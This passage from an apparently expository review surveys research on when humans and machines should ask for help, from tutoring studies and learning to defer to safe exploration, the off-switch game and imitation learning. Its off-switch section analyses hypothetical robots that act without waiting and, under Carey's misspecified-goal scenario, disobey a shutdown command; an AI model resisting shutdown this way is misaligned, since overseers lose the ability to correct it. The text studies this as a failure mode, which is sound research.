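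Pupils made fewer help-seeking errors and asked for the final hint less often, and some of this improvement lasted after the support ended. In the following month, pupils from the second study spent 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for the next one, while the comparison group spent 8. They also gave better answers to written questions about when to ask for help. But on a paper test with optional hints, they used the hints no better than other pupils, and they did not learn more geometry in either study.

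With about 30 pupils in each group, the studies could have missed a small benefit. Roll and colleagues don't rely on this explanation, because the test scores were nearly equal. They suggest that pupils who don't care about geometry may both abuse hints and learn little, which would produce the correlation even if the abuse did no harm. Or pupils may learn little from hints however carefully they read them. A longer reading time doesn't show that a pupil worked out why the hint was right.

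*When Students Should Seek Help* reports that other attempts to support help-seeking in tutoring programs also failed to raise learning, possibly because researchers had not worked out when pupils need help. Timing may matter, since *Intelligent Instructional Hand Offs* (2018) cites a study of genetics software in which avoiding help early in a sequence of problems was more strongly associated with worse learning than avoiding it later. But this is also a correlation, and the geometry trials are a good reason not to rely on it much.

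### Do the least skilled overrate themselves most?

A pupil who keeps guessing may be overconfident because they are bad at geometry. Justin Kruger and David Dunning, then at Cornell University, argued in 1999 that people who lack a skill struggle to recognise that they are doing badly, because doing so takes the same skill. The two researchers gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate their percentile, meaning the percentage of people they had outperformed. Those in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but placed themselves around the 62nd, while the best students underestimated themselves.

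If this is right, the weakest learners, who would gain the most from asking for help, are the least able to see that they need it. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that two ordinary facts could produce the same pattern. The first is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measurement are usually less extreme on another that is only loosely related to it. The second is that most people think they are better than average.

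Suppose a thousand people take a test and then estimate their percentile by drawing a number from a hat. If the numbers average 50, the estimates in each quarter of the group will also average 50. The bottom quarter, whose true percentiles average 12.5, will be 37.5 points too high, and the top quarter, who average 87.5, will be 37.5 points too low. Now suppose the numbers average 62, because people tend to overrate themselves. The bottom quarter will be 49.5 points too high and the top quarter only 25.5 points too low. The bottom quarter's error is very close to what Kruger and Dunning found in their weakest students, even though no one in the example has more insight into their own performance than anyone else.

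Kruger and Dunning replied in the same year, but according to the blog Replication Index, they answered only a lesser criticism, that an unreliable test puts some unlucky people in the bottom quarter. Even with a perfectly reliable test, the people drawing from the hat would show the same pattern.

Dunning has since defended the idea in The Psychologist, pointing to tests that avoid the regression problem. One involved 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 of whom failed. This is a better test because students can judge themselves against a pass mark without guessing how their classmates did. But general overconfidence can still make the results misleading. If all 95 had expected to pass, the 36 who failed would have been wrong and the other 59 right, again without any difference in insight between the two groups.

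A better test is whether self-estimates are more scattered among people of low ability, since the double burden should make their judgements worse, not just higher. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested this in 2020 with intelligence tests and self-assessments from 929 people, and concluded that the Dunning-Kruger pattern might be mostly a statistical artefact. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* repeats the analysis with a change that Hiller, a critic, recommended, and again finds no support for the hypothesis.

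On average, weak performers do believe they are doing much better than they are. The critics who replied to Dunning in The Psychologist call this effect strong, and deny only that it gives real evidence for the double burden. Learners who overestimate themselves this way will ask for help too seldom whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If everyone is biased upwards by a similar amount, a teacher can tell all learners to ask sooner. If the double burden is real, weak learners need some training before they can judge when to ask, and others have to watch them until then.

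The dispute is also less relevant to asking for help than it first appears, because a percentile compares a person with others over a whole test, while a learner deciding whether to ask needs to know how likely they are to be right in this case. Someone could badly overrate their grammar and still know exactly which sentences they were unsure about. Ben, in the earlier example, was too confident on every case, but his confidence still ranked the cases perfectly.

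### Wrong advice within reach

Saying "I don't know" requires a judgement about a particular question, and that judgement is easy to disturb. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that this model nearly always got wrong.

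In the first experiment, participants without the model declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The second experiment used stored wrong answers because the live model sometimes failed to respond, and the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the wrong answer appeared automatically beside each question, and when no money was at stake, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

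Across the experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without the model, but only 9.2% with it. Some of them must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as guessing when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

The model also made participants overconfident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants without the model or any incentive rated their confidence at an average of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and were right 28% of the time. Their average confidence nearly matched their accuracy, though this doesn't show that the two matched at each level of confidence. Participants with the model averaged 76 and were right 10% of the time.

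Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that following the advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had selected questions the model would get wrong, and someone who had found chatbots reliable on films had good reason to trust this one. Stronger models often answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments show that people failed to detect bad advice on questions they knew little about. Marcoccia and colleagues agree that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually good.

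The experiments show what happens when the expert is wrong. Participants could ask the model for help for free, and those without incentives did so for more than five of the six questions. They had noticed a gap in their knowledge and asked for help, but made a mistake when they evaluated the answer.

### Paying people to admit ignorance

The last three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the payments would encourage people to decline, but less when the model was available. The second part of the prediction failed in all three experiments. The middle experiment had 843 participants and reminded them of the payments at every question. Its results were as follows.

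| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No model, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Model, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Model, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people decline somewhat more often, whether or not they had the model. Those with the model also consulted it less when paid, for 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. They could evidently use their own judgement when they had a financial reason to. But the payments recovered only a small part of the loss, though larger ones might recover more.

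Among people without the model, payment raised the share of questions declined by nine percentage points and lowered the share answered correctly by only one. If they had picked the extra questions to decline at random, the share answered correctly would have fallen by nearly four points, because about 41% of the answers given without payment were right. So they probably had some idea of which answers to withhold, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

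They still answered too often. Under this payment rule, the asking threshold becomes a threshold for declining. It is 50%, because a guess that is less likely than that to be right loses money on average. Only 46% of the answers these participants gave were right, so they would have kept more money by declining every question. In the experiment that also measured confidence, paid participants without the model reported an average confidence of 38 and were right 33% of the time, but they declined just 21% of the questions. People therefore were only slightly overconfident and had a usable sense of what they didn't know, but they often answered against it. With the model, paid participants in that experiment reported an average confidence of 74, were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the questions.

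## What can be proved about when to ask and what to ask

Unlike the participants in the film experiments, a machine can follow its threshold exactly. Theorists therefore assume the learner always follows its rule, and work out which rule is best and what must be true of the world for it to succeed.

### Answering less often to be wrong less often

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. In selective classification, it may decline to classify some cases. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for declining, which is to decline when the probability of the most likely category is below a fixed threshold. This is the same rule as the asking threshold, except that the program abstains instead of asking for help.

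Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rate of declining alone. Suppose that raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes the classifier decline another 2% of all cases. It had a 19% to 20% chance of getting each of these wrong, so its errors fall by about 0.4% of all cases. Adding up such steps gives the whole trade-off between errors and declining without anyone checking an answer, but only if the classifier's probabilities are right.

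*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. For the simulated language model in the first section, which withheld 52% of its correct answers, coverage fell from 100% to about 38% and risk fell from 25% to 5%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a learner can reduce its risk to exactly zero and still answer some questions. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training examples and answers only where these rules agree. Suppose a learner knows that growths are harmless up to some unknown size and dangerous above it. It has seen harmless growths of up to 8 mm and dangerous ones from 12 mm. The cut-off could be anywhere between 8 and 12 mm, so the learner classifies a growth of 5 mm or 15 mm but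 declines to classify one of 10 mm. If the true rule is among the candidates and the examples contain no mistakes, the agreed answer must be right, because the true rule is one of those that agree.

No other strategy that never errs can answer more cases. With a finite set of candidate rules, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases it declines is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Some infinite sets of candidates have no such guarantee. For classifiers that separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases on which a learner that must never be wrong has to decline everything. They also show that under some other distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves, the learner can answer a useful share of cases.

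The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the examples contain no mistakes. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop this assumption and require only that the learner match the best candidate rule, rather than never be wrong. A learner can do this while declining a shrinking share of cases, but the exact strategy is too hard to compute, so they approximate it.

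Most working systems instead decline to answer when a confidence score is low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such systems with an ideal one that accepts all of its correct answers before any wrong one. If a model is right on 70% of all questions, the ideal version makes no errors when it answers 70% of them (a coverage of 70%), and it is right 87.5% of the time (70/80) at a coverage of 80%. Ben, the overconfident trainee in the earlier example, reaches this ideal, while Ana is right 70% of the time whatever share she answers.

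Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real and ideal systems to five causes:

- Some cases are unpredictable even for the best possible model.
- The model is too simple for the task.
- Its confidence scores put cases in the wrong order.
- The sample used to set the threshold is small.
- Training went imperfectly, or the cases have changed since.

Developers often try to improve a selective classifier by rescaling its confidence to match how often it is right. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, this improved calibration but hardly changed the order of the cases, so it did little to close the gap. More training data of the same kind won't help with unpredictable cases either, though an expert who can examine the patient might.

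### When the expert can also be wrong

A learner that declines a case assumes that whatever happens next is better than its own answer. Research on learning to defer instead compares the learner with the expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

Let p, w and c again be the learner's chance of being right, the cost of an error and the cost of asking, and let q be the expert's chance of being right. Deferring now costs c + (1 − q)w on average instead of c, so it is cheaper than acting alone when

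c + (1 − q)w < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to p < q − c/w.

With a perfect expert, q is 1 and the rule is the same as before. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and asking carries a loss of 0.15, so the threshold for a perfect expert is 85%. A learner who is 80% sure will defer under that threshold. But if the expert is right only 70% of the time on such cases, deferring raises the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.45. The right threshold for this expert is 55%. Even if asking carried no loss, the learner should keep the case, because deferring would raise the error rate from 20% to 30%.

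An expert who is less accurate than the learner on average can still be worth asking about some cases. Suppose that asking is free and that half the cases are X-rays and half are skin conditions. The expert is right on 90% of the X-rays and 50% of the skin conditions, while the learner is right on 80% of each. If the learner defers only on the X-rays, the two together are right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the learner alone and 70% for the expert alone.

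Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a machine to make this comparison by adding deferral as an extra output alongside the ordinary answers. The usual penalty is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The new method adds the negative log of the probability that it gives to deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right. Training therefore shifts probability towards deferral where the expert tends to be right.

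In the case above with free questions, suppose there are two possible answers, with chances of 80% and 20%, and the expert is right 70% of the time. The penalty is lowest when the outputs for the two answers and for deferring are in the ratio 80 to 20 to 70, which gives probabilities of about 47%, 12% and 41%. The first answer has the highest output, so the machine answers for itself. If the expert were right 90% of the time, deferring would have the highest output, and the machine would ask.

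Theorists call a training penalty consistent if minimising it leads to the best possible decisions, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) examines which penalties also work for a restricted set of models, since real models have limited flexibility. It treats the expert as a fixed predictor, an assumption that fails in a hospital where a different senior doctor is on call every night. The machine also needs a record of the expert's decisions on many past cases.

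In all these methods, the machine adopts the expert's answer unchanged. Montreuil and colleagues let the learner correct it first. In their example, the expert is a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose the learner's own forecasts are off by 2 degrees, the expert's are always 3 degrees too high, and the penalty is the square of the error. Buying the expert's forecast adds 1 to the penalty. Using that forecast unchanged then gives a total penalty of 9 + 1 = 10, compared with 4 for the learner's own. If the learner subtracts 3 degrees from the expert's forecast, the error disappears and the total is 1.

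A learner has to request several forecasts that look bad before it can work out how to correct them, and a simple learner would give up too soon. The algorithm that Montreuil and colleagues propose therefore gives extra credit to experts whose answers it has not yet learned to use. On four test streams it performed better than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the learner finds out the true outcome after every round, which is realistic for weather but not for a patient who goes home and never returns. The trainees in Brisbane who followed misguided advice to keep patients at home might have benefited from similarly learning to adjust for a particular supervisor, but they would have needed to see how enough cases turned out.

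### Learners that know what they know

In the results so far, asking helps only with the case at hand. For an apprentice, each answer should also reduce the need to ask later. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning in which the learner must never give a seriously wrong answer but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times. Each time it says this, it observes the true answer, possibly with some noise.

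In their opening example, a learner repeatedly travels from one place to another by one of three routes. Each stretch of road has some combination of three features, A, B and C, and its cost is the sum of its features' costs. A costs 1, B costs 2 and C is free. The learner knows which features each stretch has, but not what they cost.

On the first trip, it takes the middle route, which has the fewest stretches. Four of these stretches have all three features and cost 3 each, and one has only A and costs 1, so the total is 13. An ordinary learner looks for feature costs that fit these amounts and may settle on 1 for each feature. It then predicts a cost of 14 for both of the other routes and takes the middle route forever, even though the top route actually costs 12.

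A learner that keeps track of what it knows can instead work out that B and C together cost 2, since A, B and C together cost 3 and A alone costs 1. The bottom route has four stretches with all three features, one with B and C, and one with none, so the learner knows it costs 14. The top route has four stretches with all three features and two with C alone. The learner can't yet work out the cost of C, so it provisionally assumes that C is free, tries the top route and finds that C is free. From the two trips it can work out all three costs, so it never needs to experiment again.

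With d features and no noise, this learner can run into an unknown cost at most d times, because each one gives it a new independent equation. The formal definition allows situations to arrive in the worst possible order. Every answer must be within a chosen margin ε of the truth, and a single larger error makes the whole run a failure. The chance of failure must stay below a chosen δ, and the number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit.

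With noisy costs, the limit for the same problem is much higher, growing roughly as d³/ε⁴ instead of d. Even estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, to within 10 percentage points and with a 5% chance of failure, takes 185 observations under their formula, while a noise-free learner would need one.

Refusing ever to guess can also require a very large number of questions. One example is learning a rule whose answer is "yes" only if certain signs are all present, where the learner has to find out which of n signs matter. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 with 40 signs. One that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or about a million with 40 signs. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore combine the two kinds of learner when a machine has a teacher to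 demonstrate the task.

The guarantee of accuracy also requires that the truth be among the possibilities the learner considers. If the roads had a fourth feature unknown to the learner, it could miscalculate the figure for the bottom route and give the wrong answer with complete confidence. In that case, Li and colleagues still require a limit on the number of questions, but not correct answers. The learner is then like the doctor who never thought of the bone in the wrist. It can identify exactly which of its known possibilities remain open, but it learns nothing about possibilities missing from its list.

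### Deferring when the worst case looks bad

An agent that can act on the world has a further problem, because some actions do damage that no later learning can repair. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent with a mentor who can act in its place. The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what observations and rewards will follow from its actions. At each step it does the following:

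1. It ranks the world-models by how probable they are given its experience, and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It looks for the plan with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected reward under whichever of these models is least favourable to it.
3. It picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes them, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get.
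4. It defers if the mentor's figure beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

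Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, including one the designers didn't think to forbid. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof uses a "doom" model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, every observation fits the doom model as well as it fits the true model, so the agent can't rule the doom model out. As long as the doom model is among those the agent keeps, every plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

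According to the theorem, the chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability the agent initially gave the doom model. If that probability was one in a thousand, a β of 99.999% limits the risk to 1%. With a β of 95% the formula gives 50, which guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1. An agent therefore needs extreme pessimism to guard against dangers that it initially considered unlikely.

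Cohen and Hutter's work gives an argument for letting the learner decide when to ask for help. They point out that a mentor who watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. Their agent only needs the mentor to act safely when it is the mentor's turn.

The theorem assumes that one of the agent's world-models is exactly right. Cohen and Hutter can make this a weak assumption by including every world-model that a computer could simulate, but nobody can compute the agent's beliefs over such a large set. A practical agent would have to consider far fewer models, and the true one might not be among them. The performance results hold only in the long run, and they don't establish how long that takes. The agent also needs a mentor who won't cause the disaster during the early period, when the agent defers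 most.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyze safety one step at a time instead of reasoning about whole worlds. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities for the actions taken. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

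Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret, defined as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, and they want the agent to become self-sufficient, asking at a shrinking share of steps. The agent never finds out how risky an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers.

To learn anything from an answer, the agent must be able to apply it to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If the agent is in situation x but takes the mentor's action for situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. Advice for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is thus nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

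Even with this assumption, they prove that success is impossible in general. For any agent that asks at a shrinking share of the steps, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to survive but the agent almost certainly does not, so the agent's regret approaches 1 as T grows.

The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own right action. The agent can't use an answer in one section to work out the right action in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and will be wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes around 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

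Success becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume the mentor follows one policy from a known set with a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which are standard measures of how many different patterns of behaviour a set of policies can produce. For the VC case, they also assume the situations are not too concentrated on a few chosen to cause trouble.

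Their algorithm keeps a score for each candidate policy and usually follows one that has matched the mentor so far. It updates the scores by asking the mentor at occasional random moments. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not already chosen in a similar enough situation. The scores keep mistakes rare, and the second kind of question keeps each mistake small because any action the agent takes alone is one the mentor chose in similar circumstances. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

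*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where actions have permanent consequences. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help cannot know which is which. Earlier guarantees often measured only how well an agent did from wherever it ended up, so an agent in Hell could count as successful. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when each is run separately from the same start. An agent with a mentor can bring the average difference per step down to zero while asking less and less often.

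The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much as the mentor. A permanent loss of opportunity counts as a catastrophe, so an agent that avoids catastrophe stays in situations about as good as the mentor's. It then only has to act well in them, which it does by copying the mentor.

The 2025 paper says its algorithm is not ready for practical use. The reason is that the limit on the share of steps with a question can shrink very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. The agent starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. Giving it a set of demonstrations at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions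 it needs to ask.

The agent also needs a perfect measure of how far the current situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and his co-authors compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. This seems the most serious assumption, because a learner that could always recognise an unfamiliar situation would already have solved much of the problem of noticing a gap in its knowledge. The agent must also observe everything relevant about the situation. If a senior doctor relies on the smell of a wound, a machine that sees only the patient's chart can't learn the doctor's policy.

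Without a mentor, the agent's only safe choice may be to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies this case, in which a single action can do infinite harm and the agent may abstain. It proves two impossibility results on the need for caution and its limits, and gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret falls to zero if the situations always come from the same distribution.

### What demonstrations leave open

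In these theorems, the learner can ask the mentor only what to do now. A learner that also understood what the mentor was trying to achieve could handle many more cases alone. It can try to infer those aims from the mentor's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning, but the same behaviour often fits several aims equally well.

Suppose an apprentice furniture maker watches a master decide how much time to spend on each piece. The master accepts 2 extra hours of work for 10 more units of quality, and refuses 8 extra hours for the same improvement. Let v be the value of an hour, measured in units of quality. Accepting the first trade shows that 2v is less than 10, so v is below 5. Refusing the second shows that 8v is more than 10, so v is above 1.25. Watching the master make the same two choices a hundred times would not narrow this range.

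*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. If an action is the best choice under two different goals, seeing it can't make the observer certain of either goal, even if the person acts perfectly. If it is the only best action under both goals, the observer learns nothing about which one the person has. If it is the only best action under the first goal but ties with one other action under the second, an observer who gave each goal a 50% chance should raise the first to only 67%.

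The apprentice can narrow the range by asking whether the master would accept 4 extra hours for 10 units. A yes puts v between 1.25 and 2.5, and a no puts it between 2.5 and 5. Either way, the highest possible value is twice the lowest instead of four times. Three more questions chosen the same way would bring the highest and lowest values within 10% of each other.

Often the apprentice doesn't need to ask. Three extra hours for 18 units means 6 units per hour, which is worth it for every value of v in the range. Three hours for 3 units is never worth it. The right choice depends on what the apprentice doesn't yet know only when the offer is between 1.25 and 5 units per hour, such as 3 hours for 9 units. The apprentice should therefore act when all the remaining possibilities lead to the same choice, and ask when they don't. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy applies the same principle to categories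 instead of aims.

### Asking for an action, a comparison or a reason

The apprentice could put several kinds of question to the master.

| Kind of question | Example | Possible answer | What the apprentice learns about v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Should I spend 3 more hours on this table to gain 9 units? | Yes | It is below 3, so the range is 1.25 to 3 |
| Comparison | Would you rather have 10 more units, or 4 hours saved? | The 4 hours | It is above 2.5, so the range is 2.5 to 5 |
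| Reason | Why did you refuse the 8 hours? | The customer was coming that afternoon | The refusal may say nothing about v, so the range is 0 to 5 |

Asking what to do settles the current case, even if the apprentice never understands why the answer was right. But the case is whichever one the apprentice happens to be working on, so the answer may reveal little about others. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the machine chooses the situation for which it requests a demonstration. It looks for one where the goals it has not ruled out would require different actions.

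A comparison, or preference query, lets the learner choose both options, so it can split the range at any point. The options can be hypothetical, since the expert doesn't have to carry out either one. But a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, and people tend to be least consistent when two options are nearly equal in value, which is where the learner would most like to ask. If the master would be nearly indifferent between 10 units and 4 hours, the apprentice should treat the answer as weak evidence rather than a firm limit.

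The online article *Reliable prediction* warns that programs that choose to ask about the most ambiguous cases can ask people "weird" questions that reveal little. It suggests asking only questions that resemble realistic cases. For example, a master furniture maker can say whether 4 hours is too long to spend on a finish, but might have no useful opinion about 400 hours.

Asking for a reason is the only one of the three that can easily correct the apprentice's list of possibilities. The apprentice assumed that the master was weighing only time against quality, and would not have learned about the customer's deadline from any number of questions comparing the two. A reason can also replace many questions if the master says what an hour is worth. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and a machine has to interpret the reply correctly. None of the guarantees described above cover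 such answers.

### Asking permission and the off switch

A learner that is unsure what a person wants also has a reason to let that person stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a value of 0.

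Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows U will allow the action if U is 10 and stop it if U is −10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by waiting and leaving the off switch alone.

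A robot that is certain U is 10 gains nothing by waiting, because waiting and acting are both worth 10. Waiting is worth less to both robots if the human can make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3 to the uncertain robot, still more than the 2 it gets by acting. At an error rate of 40%, the two options are equally good for it. For the certain robot, a 30% error rate lowers the value of waiting to 7, so it does better to act without waiting. As in learning to defer, the decision depends on how likely each side is to be wrong.

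Later work relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the human communicate preferences imperfectly and again conclude that the machine has no reason to leave the switch alone unless it is uncertain about what the human wants.

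This conclusion applies to machines whose only aim is to serve the human's preferences. Designers can also reward asking directly. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine repeatedly chooses between "play" and "ask", and the off-switch game is a special case of this setup. The machine asks because of the rewards it has learned, and it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about human preferences. The designers must set those rewards well, which is the same problem as setting the cost of asking in the threshold rule.

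In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that uncertainty protects people only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals while trying to serve them. Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer's error in specifying the set of possible goals removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

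For example, suppose a robot doesn't know how much a person values speed, so it thinks its action is worth either 4 or 10. The programmers left out the person's dislike of noise, and the action is so loud that its true value is −10. Because both values the robot considers are positive, it can only conclude that the person is making a mistake if they reach for the switch. It therefore expects to do better by acting at once, and no amount of uncertainty about speed will change this.

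Carey's objection concerns the same problem that limits the learner on the three routes and the agent with too few world-models. In each case, the learner asks for help when the possibilities it knows about disagree, but the danger comes from one it never considered. Carey argues for machines that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For instance, a machine might obey if one small module works correctly and programmers have verified it, even when the machine's model of human goals is wrong. But he also finds difficulties with simple ways of adding such a module to a machine that learns what people value.

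## Robots and simulated agents that call for an expert

Engineers who build robots that ask for help cannot compute the idealised rules of the previous section, so they look for a warning sign in the robot's camera images, its planned action and the demonstrations it was given. Most of their experiments begin with a robot trained by behaviour cloning, which tends to fail in a characteristic way.

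### How small errors compound

Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. If the car makes a slight error and ends up half a metre to the right, it is in a position that no recording shows. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, trace the problem to ordinary machine learning's assumption that examples are independent of each other. The assumption fails for a robot because its past actions help determine what it meets next.

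In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how far a learner that copies an expert can fall short of the expert's performance. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner errs at an average rate of ε per step in the situations that the expert visits. The learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the excess can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, equivalent to failing ten steps completely. T is squared because the chance of at least one error is at most Tε, here 10%, and an error on the first step can spoil all 100. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected excess is about half as large. In both cases, doubling the length of the task can quadruple the excess.

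In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a copy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the copy act, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

The data soon include cars half a metre to the right, along with the steering that brings them back. The limit on the extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a wrong action adds at most 3 to the total cost, the main term is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 instead of 10. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is as large as T and the limit is T²ε again. DAgger therefore helps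 most where mistakes can be undone. The error rate may also differ from the one measured in the expert's situations, because the learner reaches a wider range of situations than the expert does.

DAgger needs the expert's constant attention. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, counted the expert's labels in simulated tasks. A robot arm learning to push a cylinder needed 2,000, one for each training step, and a cart learning to balance a double pendulum needed about 15,500. Their expert was a program, but a person would tire long before giving that many labels. The beginner also controls the robot throughout, which Luijkx and colleagues consider a safety problem.

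### Three early signals

Later methods try to save the expert's time by asking only at some steps. SafeDAgger (2017) trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action would differ from the expert's. When it predicts a difference, the expert takes over until the danger has passed. The second model learns from the same limited data as the first, so it is probably least reliable where the learner most needs it. Firouzkouhi and colleagues add that the second model must be maintained and tuned separately, and that it may still call the expert often if it is cautious.

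EnsembleDAgger (2019) trains several copies of the learner and requests help from the expert when their proposed actions disagree. This works if the copies guess differently in situations the demonstrations don't cover, but they may all make the same guess. In a driving simulator example from Cai and colleagues, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert would have stepped in, but the copies disagreed too little to trigger a request. Later in training, they disagreed enough to trigger one on a curve that the learner could already handle. Copies may also disagree because experts do, as with the cup that people grasp by the handle or the rim.

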